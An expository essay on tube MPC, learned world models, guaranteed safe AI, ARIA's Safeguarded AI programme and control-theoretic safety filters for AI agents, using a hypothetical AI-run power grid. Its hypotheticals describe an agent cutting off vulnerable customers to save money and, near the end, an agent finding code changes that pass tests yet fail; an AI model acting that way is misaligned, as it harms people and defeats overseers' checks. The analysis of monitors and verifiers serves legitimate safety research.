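The cube task is the clearest evidence that a margin can work with a learned model. With the limit alone, most runs were unsafe. Adding the tube made nearly all runs safe without making the planner worse at reaching the goal. On the rope task, the margin did make it worse, since SLS² missed the goal in 11% of runs and the planner without limits always reached it. On the reacher task, the tube made almost no difference. The ellipsoid of familiar states had no clear effect on the planner without a tube, with two more safe runs on the cube task and three fewer on the rope task.

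SLS² was safe in all 35 runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. So the experiment can show that SLS² is much safer than the alternatives, but not that it is safe enough for a task where one failure in a hundred would be unacceptable.

The method's theorem guarantees that the latent state stays in the tube for the length of a plan with at least the chosen probability, if the errors during operation are exchangeable with the recorded ones. To support this assumption, Nath and colleagues calibrated on the same expert demonstrations that they used to train the model, and argue that the planner meets similar transitions. Their argument becomes weaker the further the optimizer's plans depart from the demonstrations. The theorem also assumes that the ellipsoid computed at each planned state covers the possible errors at the real state. This holds automatically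 for the cube and the rope, because Nath and colleagues used the same ellipsoid at every state.

Even if the theorem holds, the robot may be unsafe for two further reasons. The tube calculation treats deviations from the plan as linear, but the learned model is nonlinear, and the theorem makes no separate allowance for the difference. The classifier may also be wrong, and the theorem does not include its probability of failure. An optimizer that searches for states the classifier accepts can exploit the classifier's mistakes, just as it can exploit the model's.

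The stated probability is also modest for the rope task, where Nath and colleagues set the conformal failure level at 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the cube and reacher tasks. Even if the 0.4 applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% probability of safety, although every rope run was safe. The plans cover five or ten steps, and the controller replans at every step, so the guarantee for a complete run is weaker still. The evidence for the good results is therefore mainly experimental, and the theorem helps to explain them but does not guarantee them.

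The tasks were also limited. Each had one safety limit, which the simulator could label exactly, and the cube task began with the cube already in the gripper. Nath and colleagues also ran their planner on two real robot arms, but without the tube or the safety limits. On a fourth simulated task, which requires a long series of pushes, the planner without safety limits succeeded only about half the time, and they did not test the robust version there.

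### Margins that react to surprise

Recorded errors go out of date if the system changes. In *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026) adjust both the latent model and the margin while the controller runs. After each step, the controller calculates its *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the new observation. The margin is proportional to this number. An observation with a predicted probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6, and one with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, so the margin is more than six times as wide after the first.

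This suits a lasting change, such as a worn joint or a faulty sensor, and the paper's simulations use abrupt changes of this sort. It is less suited to the exploitation of model errors, because the controller can measure how surprising an outcome is only after it has applied an input. It therefore still uses the old margin for the first plan that exploits an error.

The paper's safety guarantee assumes that the one-step prediction error is bounded. Its central lemma allows a margin of one predicted standard deviation, scaled by how steeply the constraint changes. For a single normal error, that leaves a 16% chance of a violation at each step, so a lower risk level needs a wider margin. The predicted standard deviation also comes from the learned model, so where the model is wrong and overconfident, the lemma allows a small margin in states that the optimizer may rate highest.

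## Which guarantees survive when the world model is open-ended?

While a reactor controller needs a model of only one reactor, an AI agent that trades, writes software or runs a public service needs a model of everything its actions might affect, including people. Nobody can list in advance all the variables in such an *open-ended* model, or all the situations it will have to cover. The theorems of robust MPC still hold wherever their premises are true, so which guarantees survive depends on which premises anyone could establish for an open-ended model.

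### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give AI systems guarantees of this kind. Their approach has three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

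Tube MPC has the same structure. The nominal model and the disturbance set W form a world model, the limits X and U are the specification, and the tube calculation serves as the verifier. The AI system can be a black box, because only outputs that pass the check take effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, since testers may miss serious failures and real conditions may differ from those tested. But a proof holds only relative to the world model, so the guarantee depends heavily on how that model handles uncertainty.

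They want the model to include its own uncertainty, for example as a probability distribution over several candidate models, but do not ask for it to be exact. For people, they suggest *nondeterminism*, where the model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and the verifier has to check the specification for all of them. Tube MPC treats disturbances the same way.

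They also give a simple formula for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model also meets it in the real world over n steps with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a controller acts every five minutes and ε is one in a million per step, the guarantee holds for a whole year with a probability of at least 90%. The formula doesn't provide a way to find ε, which must be valid for the plans that an optimizer selects.

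### Where the research stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas. The original 2024 plan was to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits, and to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow domain.

The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who launched the programme, explained that ARIA would no longer pay for a team to develop specialised AI because he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills. ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity.

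ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. The demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but by then companies had made such AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that an international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The thesis keeps physical control systems as a later goal, but the programme ends in late 2027. In its current call, open since September 2026, ARIA offers to fund teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team then attacks the software.

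Software suits the approach because a programming language defines quite precisely what a program does, although Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who got into formally verified systems through the physical hardware. Whether anyone can build a reliable model of a physical system with people in it is a harder question, and the change of plan leaves it largely untested. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and says that they "remain challenging to construct".

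### A power grid with people in it

Suppose an AI agent runs a region's power grid. Every five minutes it sets the output of generators and large batteries, posts electricity prices and sends instructions to human operators. A line that can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW) brings cheap power into the region, so the agent saves the most money when the line is full. Each step can bring up to 50 MW of unexpected demand, and the agent can change the flow by up to 100 MW per step. This is the running example in units of 100 MW, and a tube controller would plan for a flow of 950 MW.

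A real power grid can fail in more ways than a modeled one. On 28 April 2025 a blackout hit all of Spain and Portugal. A 49-member expert panel concluded that many interacting factors caused it, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power stations that disconnected automatically. The association of European grid operators published the panel's final report (ENTSO-E, 2026). None of these causes involves an AI agent, but several correspond to premises of the control theorems.

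#### A fixed list of state variables

A reactor's state needs only a short list of variables because conservation of mass and energy limits what its next temperature can depend on. For a building, the temperatures of the rooms and walls are nearly enough to predict how it will heat or cool. Engineers can include the small effects they leave out in the disturbance term w.

The physical part of a grid has equations too, but its next state also depends on things the agent does not measure. Suppose the region has 40,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, which recharge when the price is low, and the agent's model does not include how full they are. At the same flow, a low price adds no demand if the batteries are full and 200 MW if they are empty. The disturbance can then reach 250 MW, and because the agent can correct only 100 MW per step, no tube exists for a bound that large.

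Once someone notices that the model omits the batteries, an engineer can add their charge to the state. Other omissions will remain, and some are hard to fix because nobody has the measurements. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists poor visibility of distributed generation (small sources such as rooftop solar panels) among the blackout's root causes.

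A learned world model replaces the list with a latent state. The latent state may capture the batteries' effect if the data contain traces of it, but an engineer cannot easily check whether it does. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that designers of such models do not usually represent uncertainty bounds, causal links and safety constraints explicitly. If the state is incomplete, the tube's error equation is wrong, and the invariance of the set S no longer follows.

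#### A bound or a distribution for the disturbance

In an ordinary plant, W comes partly from equipment ratings, since a pump cannot deliver more than its maximum flow, and partly from records of the plant running in much the same way as it will in future. For a building, an engineer can compare old weather forecasts with the weather that followed.

Such records are a poor guide to events that have not happened yet. The panel called the Iberian blackout the first of its kind because overvoltage had not caused one before, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). Suppose a grid has run for 20 years without a particular kind of failure. At 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a yearly probability of up to 14% for that failure, even if nothing about the grid changes.

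Ammann wants a modelling language that can express both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which lists possibilities without probabilities. This lets a modeller admit what nobody knows. The verifier must then cover every listed possibility, and a list long enough to include unfamiliar failures may leave no feasible plan. The tube guarantee fails without a valid bound, and the risk level ε of a chance constraint has no known relation to how often the system will fail unless the distribution is valid.

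#### Disturbances that do not respond to the controller

People react to what a controller does, unlike the impurities in a reactor's raw material or the weather outside a heated building. Suppose a company that owns an 80 MW power station notices that the agent pays very high prices when the flow is near 950. The company starts holding back output at those times to sell it at a higher price. The disturbance can now reach 130 MW exactly where the plan keeps the system, and the old records contain nothing like it because they predate the agent.

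The tube proof covers every disturbance sequence in W, including one that an opponent chooses, so a reaction undermines the evidence that disturbances stay within W, not the proof itself. An engineer can restore the guarantee by enlarging W to include the company's full 80 MW, provided the agent has enough input to correct a disturbance of that size. Probabilistic guarantees are more fragile because chance constraints and conformal prediction rely on the error distribution staying the same while the controller acts.

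Equipment can also react. Small solar installations may switch themselves off at high voltage even when transmission grid voltage is still acceptable, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Many did so on the day of the Iberian blackout, which involved a cascade of rising voltage and generator disconnections.

A model trained on past data can also get reactions wrong for a simpler reason. In old records, low prices coincide with low demand because both occur at night. But if the agent lowers the price at six in the evening, demand goes up. Zou makes the general point that predicting what will probably happen is different from predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions.

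Dalrymple and colleagues expect this problem. They write that using powerful AI will itself create new situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift. In their example, an autonomous car has driven a million miles safely, but other drivers then get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

#### A complete list of constraints

Suppose the agent finds that the cheapest way to keep the flow under 950 on hot afternoons is to cut off the customers with the lowest compensation payments, some of whom have medical equipment at home. The line stays within its limit and every theorem holds, as in the example of the reactor's worn seal.

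In a chemical plant, the list of limits is reasonably complete because the hazards are mostly physical and engineers have known many of them for decades. In an open-ended setting, the specification has to include something like "do not harm people". Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that a formal version would need a very detailed world model. They also warn that a measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking harm once an AI system optimizes against it. Their remedies include specifications for a single context and AI tools that look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict. Ammann mentions limits on how much the system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

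Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that there is no reason to optimize for it further once it does. This makes the system mild about safety, as in the pink car example, but the grid agent still need not be mild about saving money, which led it to cut off customers.

#### A safe set to retreat to

Recursive feasibility needs a terminal set where the system can safely remain. Operators can often cool a reactor down and stop it, and a building can go without heating for a few hours. A grid has no comparable safe shutdown, because switching it off is the failure that the agent must prevent. According to Digital Substation, restoring power after the blackout took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

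The obvious emergency measure, disconnecting some customers, helps if the grid is short of power but can push the voltage up further if it is already too high. The right response therefore depends on what is going wrong, and the agent has to diagnose the problem with the same model that may have caused it. Another option is to hand control to human operators, but they may be out of practice after years of watching the agent. If so, they can rescue the grid from fewer situations than before, and no one has measured the change.

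Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car, and they ask for a trustworthy backup system with a more modest specification. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it moves to a safe mode unless the verifier renews the approval. The time limit makes the verifier's task easier, but the scheme still needs a safe mode.

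#### Enough control authority

The agent can cancel a disturbance only if its own inputs are at least as large. Engineers can give a reactor enough cooling for the most heat its reaction can release, but the grid agent depends on operators who may not follow its instructions and on companies that may not want to sell. Suppose operators have to approve 60 of its 100 MW and are too busy to do so one night. The agent then has 40 MW and can't cancel a 50 MW disturbance, so the tube guarantee fails.

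A lack of control authority was central to the Iberian cascade. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel cited the system's inability to control overvoltage. Speed also matters, because the cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, and a controller that acts every five minutes might not have acted at all.

Giving the agent more power would solve this problem, but an agent that can move 500 MW per step to cancel a disturbance of that size can also cause one if its model is wrong.

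### Can anyone establish the bound?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI, some of whom favor formal verification in general, think that most of the guarantees that matter would not hold with an open-ended world model. A *sound* world model may be imprecise, but it must never exclude something that really happens. The critics doubt that a sound model of anything as complex as human psychology could be precise enough to permit useful actions. They also doubt that anyone can formally specify that an AI must not manipulate people.

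Critics also see an inconsistency in how supporters present the idea. Supporters argue that it is important because of very capable AI in the open world, but they argue that it is feasible by pointing to closed, well-understood domains. The critics add that if supporters really had a guarantee, they would not need to plan for monitors that watch for its failure.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a theoretical objection. It proves that every sound verifier whose proofs a computer could list one by one is unable to verify some cases, because they contain more information than its formal system can handle. Extra computing power does not help. This is less serious for a gatekeeper, which can refuse whatever it cannot verify. However, the gatekeeper may then refuse safe and useful actions, much as an oversized tube does.

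Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

- The world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount.
- An AI that is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably must live in a world that is predictable enough for such plans. Sufficiently accurate models must therefore be possible.
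- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The second answer is the weakest. A plan can succeed if the AI predicts one course of events fairly well and corrects its mistakes along the way, but a guarantee also has to cover everything else that might happen. The third answer is right that explicit assumptions are easier to check. A regulator can dispute a stated figure of 50 MW, for example. Other approaches also rest on uncertain assumptions, but that does not make this assumption true.

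Supporters have also explained that a sound model must contain every behaviour that is possible and relevant, but does not have to predict how a person will behave. In the grid example, the company cannot hold back more than 80 MW, and the home batteries cannot draw more than 200 MW, whatever their owners decide. With the original 50 MW, the total disturbance is at most 330 MW. The agent would need at least 330 MW of fast corrections instead of 100, and it would have to plan for a flow of 670 MW instead of 950 MW. A grid operator might accept that. But the bound is sound only because someone knew about the company and the batteries, and adding further possibilities soon uses up the line's whole capacity.

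Supporters of the idea do not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on individual choices that do not average out, but they consider electricity grids a good fit. However, whether people's choices average out depends partly on what the agent does. In this example, the agent sets the price. If all 40,000 batteries follow that price, their total demand jumps between 0 and 200 MW, whereas if each switched on independently with a probability of one half, the total would have a standard deviation of only 0.5 MW.

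The two sides disagree more about general-purpose AI than about grids and software. For a limited domain, they disagree about how large a sound bound would be and who would pay for it. Neither side has shown how to get a sound bound for an agent that can talk to anyone about any subject.

### What remains without a trusted bound

The theorem still holds as a conditional statement, and it is useful in that form. If the flow exceeds 1,000 MW under a correct tube controller, at least one premise must be false, and engineers have a short list of premises to check. The theorem also shows where to focus effort. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine those most carefully.

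A controller can also detect when its bound fails. After each step, it subtracts the predicted flow from the measured flow and raises an alarm if the difference is outside W. This never happens if W is correct and the meters work, so a single alarm shows that something is wrong with the model or the measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, followed by a switch to the backup system. This partly answers the critics' remark about monitors, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor tests one of its conditions.

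However, the alarm comes late, just like a margin that reacts to surprise. If the agent plans for 950 and the disturbance is 80, the flow is already at 1,030 when the monitor reacts. To survive the first violation, the agent would have to plan for 920 and have a backup that can cope from there. That amounts to setting a second, larger disturbance bound, which may also be wrong.

Slow changes give more warning. Suppose errors have exceeded 40 MW on 1% of past steps, and the monitor then counts five such errors in 100 steps. If the errors are independent and the old rate still applies, the chance of five or more is about 0.3%, so the agent can widen its margin before any error exceeds 50 MW. A sudden failure gives no such warning. No monitor can detect harm to something it does not measure, such as the customers with medical equipment.

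The strongest surviving guarantees are for narrow subsystems. Suppose a large battery has its own small controller that measures temperature and charge directly and rejects any command that would take either outside its limits. The controller needs a model of the battery but not of traders or operators, and its guarantee holds whatever commands the agent sends. As a real example from software, Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified components withstood prolonged attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

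A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts has such a guarantee. A solar installation that disconnects at high voltage protects its own equipment and may be working as designed. If thousands disconnect within a minute, the grid loses their power and the remaining equipment has to compensate. A safety proof for the whole grid would have to include these interactions, which again requires a model of the grid.

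### Control theory for AI agents

Since 2025, several research groups have argued that control theory should be applied directly to AI agents. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues criticize *guardrails*, the safety filters that many companies put around language models to block outputs classified as unsafe. They argue that harm often comes from a sequence of actions, not from the content of one output, and that refusing to act can itself be dangerous, as when an agent driving a car refuses to steer and crashes.

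They replace the classifier with a calculation of how close the system will come to failure. Let ℓ(s) be the distance of a state s from failure, negative if the failure has already occurred. The *safety value* of a situation is

> V = the largest value, over all ways of acting, of the smallest ℓ(s) from now on.

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. For the grid, ℓ is 1,000 MW minus the flow. Suppose the flow is 930 MW, demand is about to rise by 150 MW in each of the next two steps, and the agent can cut the flow by at most 100 MW per step. Even with the maximum cuts, the flow rises to 980 MW and then 1,030 MW, so V is −30. A guardrail that checks only the current flow would not detect this, because the flow is still 70 MW below the limit.

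The filter estimates this value for each action the agent proposes. If the value is positive, it allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest value it can find. The filter therefore detects danger and also provides a response to it, like the backup rule of a tube controller.

Unlike an ordinary controller, a language-model agent receives text, so Pandya and colleagues use the model's latent representation of that text as the state from which they compute the safety value. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning to compute this value and tested it in three simulations, in which an agent steered a car around obstacles, shopped online within a budget, or gave advice to a driver. They report that it predicted failures more accurately than guardrails trained on indirect labels, without making the agents worse at their tasks. The same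 filter can protect different agents because it doesn't need access to their internal workings.

The formulation uses the mathematics of control theory but lacks the guarantee of tube MPC, because the trained network only approximates the safety value and the equation behind it averages over what may happen next, whereas tube MPC plans for the worst case.

It also assumes that each latent state decodes to a single state of the world. Pandya and colleagues mention in a footnote that a latent state may fit many world states, all of which would then have to be safe. Suppose the text the grid agent has read is compatible with any flow between 940 and 1,010. A single estimate of 975 looks safe, but the full range includes flows that count as failures. Covering the full range would again require a bound, now on the error of the agent's own representation.

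*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, says that learning-based MPC keeps its constraints, but that putting a language model into the loop gives up the formal guarantees of classical MPC. The survey also describes a common remedy, a filter that changes the language model's command as little as possible while keeping the system inside a safe set. This filter requires known dynamics and a known safe set.

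Other proposals narrow the problem to a part that can be modelled. Control engineers restrict a system's operating range when they cannot control all of it, and *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) borrows this approach for AI agents. It leaves most of an agent's behaviour unmodelled and formally checks only the critical operations before the agent carries them out.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) treats the agent as a feedback controller and the software around it as the plant. An engineer chooses a few true-or-false facts to describe the situation, so the agent's work becomes movement between a finite number of states. The method uses logs of past runs to build a filter that keeps the probability of an unsafe outcome below a chosen threshold during a task of limited length. The certificate should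 hold for any agent that respects the filter. The paper tests one filter, built from the logs of a simple scripted agent, on that agent and on three language models.

The certificate transfers in this way only if the chosen facts include everything that affects the outcome. Suppose one of the facts is "the tests passed". When the scripted agent changes the grid's control software and the tests pass, the change may be safe 99% of the time. A stronger agent that searches for any change that passes the tests can reach the same recorded state with software that fails much more often, and the difference would not appear in the logs.
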